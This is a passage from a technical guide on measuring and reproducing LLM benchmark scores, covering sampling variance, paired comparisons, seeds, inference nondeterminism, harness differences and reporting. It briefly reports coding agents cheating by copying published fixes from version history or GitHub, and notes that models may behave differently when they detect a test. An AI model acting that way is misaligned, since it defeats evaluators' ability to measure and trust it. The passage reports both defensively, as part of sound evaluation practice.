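The last column leaves out B/M, which is right if the claim concerns only these 30 problems, for example that one model beat another on the 2025 AIME. The last and middle columns correspond to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) explains how to estimate the uncertainty of each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two other cases where only the fixed questions matter: a driving test whose questions are public, and a list of important open problems. But most people who read a contest score want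 to know how good the model is at mathematics, so they need the middle column, and the values there barely improve after the first few samples.

An evaluator can get the standard error in the middle column without knowing B or W by averaging the samples for each item, taking the standard deviation of those averages, and dividing by √M. To estimate W separately, the evaluator can average (c/k)(1 − c/k) × k/(k − 1) over the items, where c is the number of correct samples out of k for each item. Many evaluators instead run the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the items.

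### Questions before samples

If V is the total B + W, then B is ρV and W is (1 − ρ)V. Putting these into the variance formula gives

variance of the score = (V/M) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With one sample per item the variance would be V/M, so k samples of the same item do the work of

effective number of samples = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.45, four samples on the same problem are about as informative as 1.7 independent samples, and drawing more can never raise that figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.2. Drawing 64 samples for each of 30 problems is therefore about as informative as drawing one sample for each of 65 problems.

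Survey statisticians have long used this formula for people in the same household, who tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick applied it to Brown and colleagues' logs, which have 10,000 samples per problem, and found values of ρ from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on grade-school and competition problems. For estimating a benchmark mean, the 10,000 samples per problem therefore gave as much information as 1.6 to 2.5 independent ones. This holds only for the mean over similar problems in general, since 10,000 samples per problem measure accuracy on the particular problems in the logs almost exactly.

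An evaluator who can choose should add problems before adding samples. For the same model and a total of 1,920 responses, the standard error is 5.7 points with 64 samples on each of 30 problems, 1.6 with four samples on each of 480, and 1.0 with one sample on each of 1,920. Bay and Yearick suggest stopping at about 1/ρ samples per problem, which is roughly two, and using the remaining samples on new problems. That isn't always possible. The AIME, for example, has only 30 problems a year, and taking four samples per problem instead of one is an easy way to reduce the standard error from 8.4 points to 6.4.

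Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions and its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets items with success rates above 50% right and the rest wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and extra samples can no longer reduce any of it.

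### Comparing two models on the same questions

An unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, so much of the luck in the questions cancels out if the evaluator compares the models item by item. Suppose two models answer the same 500 items. Model A alone is right on 36 of them, model B alone is right on 24, and on the other 440 both are right or both are wrong. A leads by 12 items, or 2.4 percentage points. Counting each item as +1, −1 or 0,

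standard error of the gap = √[(share of items on which they differ − gap²) / M] = √[(0.12 − 0.024²) / 500]

which is 1.5 points. If both models score about 80% and the evaluator treats the results as two unrelated tests, the standard error is √(2 × 0.16 / 500), or 2.5 points. Pairing narrows the 95% interval for A's lead from between −2.6 and 7.4 points to between −0.6 and 5.4, at no extra cost.

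The narrower interval still includes zero. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 24 would occur about 15% of the time. A is probably better, but the evidence is weak.

Pairing requires the results for every item, but many reports give only totals. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one sample per item, the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. This can serve as a rule of thumb when a report gives only totals. In the example, it gives 1.8 points, close to the true 1.5.

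Wang also found that when two models are compared question by question (a paired comparison), the randomness in their answers usually causes more variation than the choice of questions. The same questions are hard for similar models, so pairing removes most of the variation due to the questions, but each model's own randomness remains. Averaging over many samples therefore helps much more in a paired comparison than it does for a single score. On HumanEval's 164 problems, with models around 50% accuracy, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one sample per problem. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

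Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. Let D be the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two models' success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g at the usual 5% significance level,

items needed = 7.85 × (D + (W for A + W for B) / k) / g²

Suppose each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Then D is 1/12 and each W is 1/6. Detecting a gap of three points takes about 3,630 questions with one sample each, 1,450 with four samples each, and 730 with unlimited samples. (Miller's example gives 969 for the last case because it puts D at 1/9.) Taking four samples per question cuts the number of questions by more than half but raises the number of responses per model from about 3,600 to 5,800. New questions are therefore a better use of computing time, but extra samples are a good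 substitute when no more questions are available.

Under the same assumptions, a 30-problem contest with one sample per problem can reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Unlimited samples per problem would lower this minimum only to 15 points.

Models that differ a lot are easy to rank. Hariri and colleagues compared 20 model configurations on 120 competition problems and found that a ranking from one sample per problem had an average correlation of 0.967 with the ranking from all 80 samples. This suggests that chance variation in the sampled answers mostly reorders models with similar scores. The problems were the same each time, so the comparison doesn't test how much rankings depend on the choice of problems.

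A leaderboard of six models also involves 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six models were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false "significant" difference at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and six open models, claims about which model beat which were reliable only when the analysis accounted for the number of comparisons and the fact that all the models answered the same questions.

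### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading benchmark, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding a term for questions in the same group:

clustered variance = simple variance + (1/M²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

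Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum is over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the model always gets the questions in a group all right or all wrong, each group counts as one observation. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term averages to zero.

Miller calculated clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the simple one 0.44, so an evaluator who ignored that questions share passages would report about a third of the real uncertainty. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.62 and the simple one 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, clustering raised the standard error by only about 10%.

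Repeated samples of the same problem also form a group. An evaluator who treats 64 samples on each of 30 problems as 1,920 independent results will report a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 5.7. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles pairing, groups and multiple comparisons.

Reported standard errors often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, an interval labelled 95% will contain the true value only about two thirds of the time.

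### Tests with few questions

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many new benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation. The failure is clearest when a model gets a perfect score. If it answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model could never miss a question of this kind.

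They recommend a Bayesian interval instead. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely and then updates on the results. After S correct answers to N questions,

accuracy ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

This is the same family of curves that describes success rates in the theory of coverage. For a score of 30 out of 30, the middle 95% of the curve runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, an older formula that needs no starting assumption, gives almost the same range, 88.6% to 100%.

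Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. The usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on benchmarks with 100 questions, and less often on smaller ones. Intervals made by resampling the results (the *bootstrap*) were also too narrow. Bayesian and Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same even spread that the method assumes. With other spreads, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the usual ones.

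For a single score from 100 independent questions, the difference between 92.5% and 95% is small, and ignoring that questions share passages, as they do in DROP, causes a much larger error. The objection matters more when a small test also has groups of questions, because clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem too. In Bowyer's simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every size. With several samples on each of 30 problems, the Bayesian model likewise has to treat each problem as a group, because the simple Beta formula would count every sample as a new question. When two language models take the same small test, the Bayesian method can also pair their results on each question, and it gives the probability that one language model is better, which is usually what people want to know.

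### Seeds, and gains that disappeared

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing it gives a new sample of answers to the same questions. Using the same seed again helps to reproduce a result, but it also reproduces any effect chance had on that result.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each. Scores on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. They then retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, using ten seeds, the same software and the best settings for each model. All the models in this table started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The ± figures are standard deviations between single runs.

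| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The three Open-RS models were originally reported to gain 10% to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks, but none was significantly better than the base model in the retest. DeepScaleR's gain persisted, with a lead of 8.3 points on the 2024 problems and 8 points on the 2025 problems. The standard error of a ten-run average is the standard deviation divided by √10, so the 8.3-point lead has a standard error of 2.6 points, counting only chance variation in the answers.

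Random seeds probably don't explain the lost gains on their own. The Open-RS developers averaged scores over 32 samples per problem, which would shrink a standard deviation of 5 points to less than 1. Differences in prompts, settings or software between the original tests of the new models and those of the base model are a more likely cause.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Results in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) show why fewer may not be enough. With eight samples per problem, Qwen3-1.7B scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on the same HMMT contest under three seeds. Its average over four contests varied less, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

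Software agents' scores also vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs more consistent, and it cut one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. In one example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, but then the model wrote "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. It went on to look in different places and fixed the bug only in the second run.

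The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. To detect a true improvement of g points at the usual levels,

runs needed for each agent = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation)² / g²

which comes to nine runs for a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. An announcement of a two-point gain from one run each is therefore very weak evidence, even as a claim about these 500 tasks alone.

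Chance in training also affects a model's score, and rerunning the evaluation doesn't measure that effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% for three training runs that differed only in their seed. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. Showing that a training method works, and not just that one model is good, therefore requires several training runs.

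### Reporting the best run

All the errors described so far are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. But if a developer runs a benchmark several times and publishes only the highest score, chance biases the published score upwards. When the scores follow a bell curve, the amount by which the best run is expected to exceed the average depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of their scores.

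| Runs | Excess, in standard deviations | Coding agent (standard deviation 1.5 points) | 30-problem contest, one sample each (6.2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 11.6 |

Bjarnason's data are consistent with this. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs with one of the scaffolds, and its best run scored 26.4%, 2.5 points above that average.

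Reporting only the best run also favours models whose scores vary more. The standard deviations in Bjarnason's experiment ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. If two agents at those extremes had the same average, the best of ten runs would put the more variable one ahead by about 1.7 points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives an extreme case from a single office task, filing an expense claim. A Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored only 0.10 on another run.

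The same bias arises when developers choose between variants of a model, a prompt or a scaffold. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the 30-problem contest, with one sample per problem, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each prompt. The winning prompt will score about 82% on average, but its expected score on a rerun with fresh samples is 70%. Real prompts differ a little in which problems they help with, so part of the winner's lead may come from these particular 30 problems. That part would remain in a rerun on the same contest and disappear only with new problems.

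## Running an evaluation that others can repeat

A second team that reruns a benchmark may get a different score by chance, or because it used different software, a different hosting company or a machine with less memory. A published percentage doesn't include these details, so evaluators who want others to check their results have to record how they got them.

### What a harness does

A *harness* is the software that runs a benchmark. It builds a prompt from each item, sends it to the model, retries if the connection fails, grades the answer and computes the score. To test an agent, it also runs each task in a separate *container*, an isolated workspace with its own files and limits on memory and processing power.

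Three free harnesses suit different jobs. EleutherAI, a research group, wrote lm-evaluation-harness mainly to compare open models on standard question sets. Each benchmark is a short configuration file, and the software can score a model by the probability it gives each answer option instead of by the text it writes. Commercial services often don't reveal these probabilities.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The solver can be a single model call or an agent with tools, and evaluators can read every step in a log viewer. Stanford University's HELM runs the same scenarios on many models under the same conditions and publishes the prompts and responses. It also reports measures other than accuracy, such as calibration, and is most useful to people who want a ready-made comparison.

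*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends shared harnesses such as Inspect. They are less prone to error than home-made ones and make results easier to replicate. But two good harnesses can still give the same model very different scores.

### One model, three MMLU scores

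In June 2023, the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published. To find out why, Hugging Face compared three implementations of the benchmark. LLaMA-65B scored about 49% with the version of lm-evaluation-harness current at the time, and about 64% with both HELM and the benchmark's original code.

The programs used slightly different prompts and also scored the model's answer in different ways. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model's most likely next tokens are "The" at 40%, "B" at 25% and "A" at 15%. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so it would pick B and mark the item correct. HELM took the most likely token overall, "The", and would mark the item wrong. The lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full text of each option, so the result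 would also depend on how the options were worded.

The choice even changed the ranking of models. Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B in the lm-evaluation-harness but lower in the other two. EleutherAI later changed its implementation to match the original code, so a score from that harness is hard to interpret without the version number.

### Two scores for o3-mini

A larger gap appeared in early 2025. OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved more than 32% of FrontierMath's problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, ran the public version of the model and got 11%. On a few hundred problems, a gap of 21 points is too large to be due to chance.

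Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. Its lead mathematician later read the extremely long reasoning from the high-scoring run and thought the public had no way to get the same performance. So both scores may be correct, but for different systems. The 11% was the relevant score for what a paying customer would get, and the 32% for what the model could do with a large budget. OpenAI hadn't published enough detail for readers to tell which of these its score measured.

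Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page is a good example of what to publish. It includes the whole prompt, which states the limits on the model. The model has a hard limit of one million tokens and must submit an answer at 660,000 tokens, and each run of its code is limited to 30 seconds. The page also lists the exact versions of eight software libraries, links to the code and logs every change to the problems.

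### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical answers

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text, and the cause starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added can affect the sum. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model adds up a huge number of values for every token, so adding them in a different order slightly changes the logits. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one has the higher logit.

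Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the changing order is mostly not caused by the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finishing their work in an unpredictable sequence, although that is a common explanation. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

The *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together, changes with how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. *Kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, split long sums differently for small and large batches to stay fast.

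The lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

All 1,000 responses were identical when the kernels added numbers in the same order for every batch size. These kernels are slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model they increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. They guarantee identical results only within a single type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system, ReproFuse, that extends the guarantee across different types by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation.

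### How much rounding changes a score

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero in three number formats. For each format they used 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. BF16, the usual format, has 16 bits and is accurate to between two and three significant digits. FP16 also has 16 bits but is a little more precise, and FP32 has 32 bits and is accurate to about seven digits. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 set-ups for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

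| Number format | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.2 points | 1.0 points |
| FP16 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.1 |

The 12 runs differed only in hardware and batch size, but their standard deviation of 9.2 points means the best and worst were at least six AIME problems, or 20 points, apart. On MATH-500, more than 90% of the problems got different responses in BF16, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out over 500 problems.

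The two models that weren't trained for long reasoning varied much less on the AIME, with standard deviations under 2 points. Their responses were short, so there were fewer chances for a near-tie between tokens to go the other way. Near-ties were also common in the reasoning models. In one example, the leading tokens "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.8% and 43.9% on one set-up, while on another both were at about 46.6%, with "have" slightly ahead.

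Yuan and colleagues report that numerical precision also affects random sampling. With 16 samples per AIME problem in BF16, the DeepSeek model's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups, which they attribute largely to rounding. But chance alone would produce nearly the same spread. With the values from the previous section, the formula for the variance of a score gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points for 16 fresh samples on each of 30 problems. Once rounding makes two runs diverge, the rest of the text is in effect a new sample, so averaging over many samples already accounts for this variation.

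So temperature zero is a poor choice for measuring a reasoning model. It gives one answer per problem, which depends partly on the hardware, and it hides the variation that repeated samples would show. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs, or FP32 for anyone who must use a single run at temperature zero. FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than FP32. Customers of a commercial service can't choose the number format or the batch size, so they can't use FP32 or LayerCast.

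### Agents on machines with more memory

In tests of agents, the machine that runs the tasks affects the score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when Anthropic's scores on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because their containers had crashed.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated the recommendation as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system allows short bursts above the recommended amount. To see how much this difference mattered, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit.

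| Resources | Tasks that failed because of the infrastructure | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, so the agents must have been solving tasks that they couldn't solve before.

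One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a large set of data science libraries. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it runs out before the agent has written any code. Other language models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed in both cases. A strict limit therefore favors models that use less memory, and changing the limit can change which of two models scores higher.

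The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten samples each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy services respond more slowly, but it didn't measure this.

Anthropic recommends giving every task a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit. The two should be far enough apart to prevent crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ by more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the set-ups match. The same method was later used to set the time, memory and processing power for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

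### The same scaffold for every model

Developers usually test their models with their own scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, instead ran every model on SWE-Bench Pro with one simple scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives the agent a command line as its only tool. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares some of the results with the developers' figures and with runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

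| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

By the developers' figures, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by about 4 points. With the same scaffold for both, it trails by about 6. Neither comparison is wrong. The uniform set-up shows which model does better with a bare command line, while a customer who would use GPT-5.4 inside Codex anyway should care more about the result there. Even in Codex, CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 was 3 points below OpenAI's, and nothing published explains the rest of the gap. (OpenAI's later audit judged about 30% of this benchmark's tasks to be broken, which makes all of these percentages doubtful as measures of skill.)

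CAIS also had to repair its harness, an open-source framework called Harbor. An agent with a command line could search the project's version history for the published fix or download the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS gave each agent a fresh copy of the project with no history, restored the original history only for grading, and blocked GitHub's addresses. CAIS contributed these fixes to Harbor and published its own version of the dataset. It warned that the official copies might still have the problem and that stronger models could find other ways to cheat.

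CAIS also records the hardware, which is 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory per task, and the time limit of 100 minutes. Another team can therefore check whether a different result comes from the model or from a smaller machine.

### Exact replay and a compatible result

"Reproducible" can mean that a rerun produces the same text, or that it produces a score close enough to the original. Hariri and colleagues call the first *exact replay* and the second *distributional reproducibility*.

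Exact replay requires the same inputs, random numbers, software and hardware. The record of a run has to include the number format, the kernels, how the server grouped requests, every response, and every choice by a voting rule or verifier. Each sample needs its own stream of random numbers, derived from the run, the item and the sample's number. If samples share a single stream, a request that finishes early could use random numbers meant for another.

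Exact replay helps find bugs, but it repeats any luck in the original run, so it does little to show that a result is sound. It is also impossible with a commercial service.

For a claim about how good a model is, the relevant standard is distributional reproducibility, where the evaluator states in advance how far apart two results may be. Suppose a team draws four samples on each of 30 contest problems and gets 70%. The standard error for those 30 problems is 3.1 points, so the gap between two such runs has a standard error of √2 × 3.1, or 4.4 points. A second team that gets 63% has reproduced the result, but one that gets 55% has probably done something differently.

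A rerun has to repeat every random part of the process. If the score is the accuracy of a vote over 16 samples, the second team must draw 16 new samples per question and vote again. Resampling the old responses leaves out the chance variation in new ones, so the resulting interval will be too narrow.

Saved responses let anyone check results with much less compute, because they can apply a different grader or voting rule without running the model again. Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 responses for this purpose.

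### Before the run

The first step is to write down the claim and the measure that would support it, such as coverage at 80 for the claim that a model can find a proof within 80 tries. This prevents the evaluator from computing several measures and publishing the most flattering one, which inflates a score just as publishing the best of several runs does.

Next, the evaluator fixes the hosting company and the versions of the items, prompt, model and harness. A hosting company may compress a model's weights to save memory (quantisation) or set a lower limit on input length than the developer does. The record should also state whether safety filters were on and, for an agent, the scaffold, processors, memory and time limit.

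The next choices are the number of samples, the temperature and the token budget. Two to four samples per item are usually enough to estimate a model's score on similar problems in general, and any money left over is better spent on more items. The developer's recommended temperature is a sensible default. The token budget needs more care than it usually gets. In one of Hariri and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b hit a limit of 81,920 tokens in 16% of its responses to competition problems at high effort, and never at low effort. A tighter limit would have penalised high effort even more.

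### The pilot and the grader

A pilot on a few items catches most of the expensive mistakes. The evaluator reads the full transcripts to find cut-off responses, answers in the wrong format and refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends comparing early results with published scores, because a large difference may mean that the hosting company is running a damaged version of the model or, as with o3-mini, that the published score came from a different system.

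Items used to adjust the prompt or settings can't count towards the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using a few items for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test. This split would be a bad idea on a small benchmark. A 30-problem contest would have at most nine problems left for the final test, and at 70% accuracy with one sample per problem, the standard error would be 15 points. It is better to tune on an older contest and keep all 30 problems for the score.

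The grader needs testing before the full run. People mark a sample of answers from every model without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the evaluator then calculates the grader's error rate for each model. Submitting an empty answer and a known correct one takes a few minutes and can reveal the worst faults.

### The run and the audit

During the run, the harness should save every prompt, response and verdict, and mark refusals, cut-off responses, connection failures and retries separately. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a model declined a question or ran out of tokens. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceeded the token limit, and the two problems need very different fixes.

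After the run, the evaluator audits the items. In its guide, the International Network tells evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". Reading only those would miss the most important problem CAIS found, because an agent that copies the published fix passes the task and its result looks normal. Auditing only failures also tends to raise the score. Auditing a random sample of all the items, with the models' answers hidden, avoids both problems. The Network also recommends automatic scans for cheating, which can find suspicious passes in long agent transcripts that nobody has time to read.

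The evaluator then compares the models' scores question by question and calculates the standard error of the difference from those paired results, grouping related questions.

### What to publish

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should include the audit results, any requirements that are tested but not stated in the task, the contamination checks, and a second score on the items that passed the audit. He points out that OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro didn't meet this standard. OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so other teams couldn't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate their scores.

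Results for each item are the most useful thing to publish. Anyone can then compare them with another model's item by item, remove items that turn out to be faulty, or count refusals differently. If the questions have to stay private, the evaluator can still publish a table of item numbers and results.

### What it costs

These are rough estimates for comparing two models on 500 mathematics problems with four samples each. They assume 15,000 tokens per response, $10 per million tokens, two minutes to mark an answer and ten minutes to check an item.

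| Step | Cost | On a small budget |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the measure | An hour | Keep |
| Fix and record the versions | An hour or two | Keep |
| Set samples, temperature and token budget, then run | $600 | One sample per item, $150 |
| Pilot and read transcripts | Under $10 and half a day | Read 20 transcripts |
| Test the grader on 200 marked answers | 7 hours | Mark 50 answers per model |
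| Audit about 110 items | 18 hours of expert time | Check 30 random items |
| Log refusals, cut-offs and retries | Almost nothing | Keep |
| Calculate paired errors | Minutes | Keep |
| Publish item-level results and a cleaned score | Half a day | Publish the item-level results |

The audit is the most expensive step, and a team without experts may have to leave most of it to others. If the team publishes results for each item, others can find the faulty items later and correct the score. Saving money on the pilot is a bad idea, because a wrong token limit can ruin the whole run. Hard tasks for agents can cost far more than this per attempt, which makes it more tempting to take fewer samples, but the score from a single agent run can easily be off by a couple of points.

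### How this compares with official guidance

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of its own guidance, AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The steps above follow the same order. The International Network's guide builds on the draft and gives more detail about running a test, but it doesn't cover how to interpret results or most of the issues specific to agents, including how to set up their containers.

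The guide also covers a risk that these steps could miss, which is that a model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. It recommends reporting any response in which a model mentions being tested, and warns that a model can detect the test without mentioning it. This probably matters little for arithmetic, but it could decide the result of a test of whether a model will misbehave.

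The guide leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. The cases in this section suggest starting with the record of versions and settings, because the largest unexplained gaps, such as the 21 points for o3-mini, came from differences that a page of documentation would have revealed.

### A complete results statement

A full statement can be short. This one uses made-up models and numbers.

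> Model A answers short-answer contest problems correctly more often than model B when each has one try. Counting refusals and cut-off responses as wrong, single-sample accuracy is 81.4% for A and 78.6% for B, a lead of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0, from paired results). Each model answered all 500 items of version 1.2 of the benchmark four times between November 10 and 12, 2026. We used the developers' own services with the standard safety filters on, a temperature of 1.0, high reasoning effort, a limit of 64,000 tokens and no tools. We chose the prompt using 40 problems from an older contest. Of A's 2,000 responses, 1,628 were correct, 322 were wrong, 14 were refusals and 36 were cut off at the token limit. The same counts for B were 1,572, 402, 6 and 20. We retried 11 failed connections for A and 4 for B, all successfully, and never retried a refusal. Two people marked 100 random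 responses from each model without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had rejected one correct answer from each model and accepted one wrong answer from B. A language model that hadn't seen the answers flagged 48 items, and mathematicians confirmed faults in 20 of them. They found none in a random sample of 60 other items. On the remaining 480 items, A scores 83.3% and B scores 80.0%, a lead of 3.3 points (1.1 to 5.6). The prompt, code, responses, item-level results and list of faulty items are public.

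A reader who thinks refusals and cut-off responses shouldn't count can divide 1,628 by 1,950 and 1,572 by 1,974 to find that A's lead grows to 3.9 points. Readers can also work out that the 452 unflagged items could still contain about 20 more faults, even though the 60 that were checked had none.

The item-level results can also be used to predict the result of a rerun. Suppose the average variance of a single right-or-wrong result on the same item is 0.07 for each model. With four samples on each of 500 items, the chance error in the gap is √((0.07 + 0.07) / (4 × 500)), or 0.84 points, and the difference between the gaps in two such runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A second team using the same items and settings should therefore find A ahead by between 0.5 and 5.1 points about 95% of the time. If it finds B ahead, the two teams can compare their records to look for the cause.
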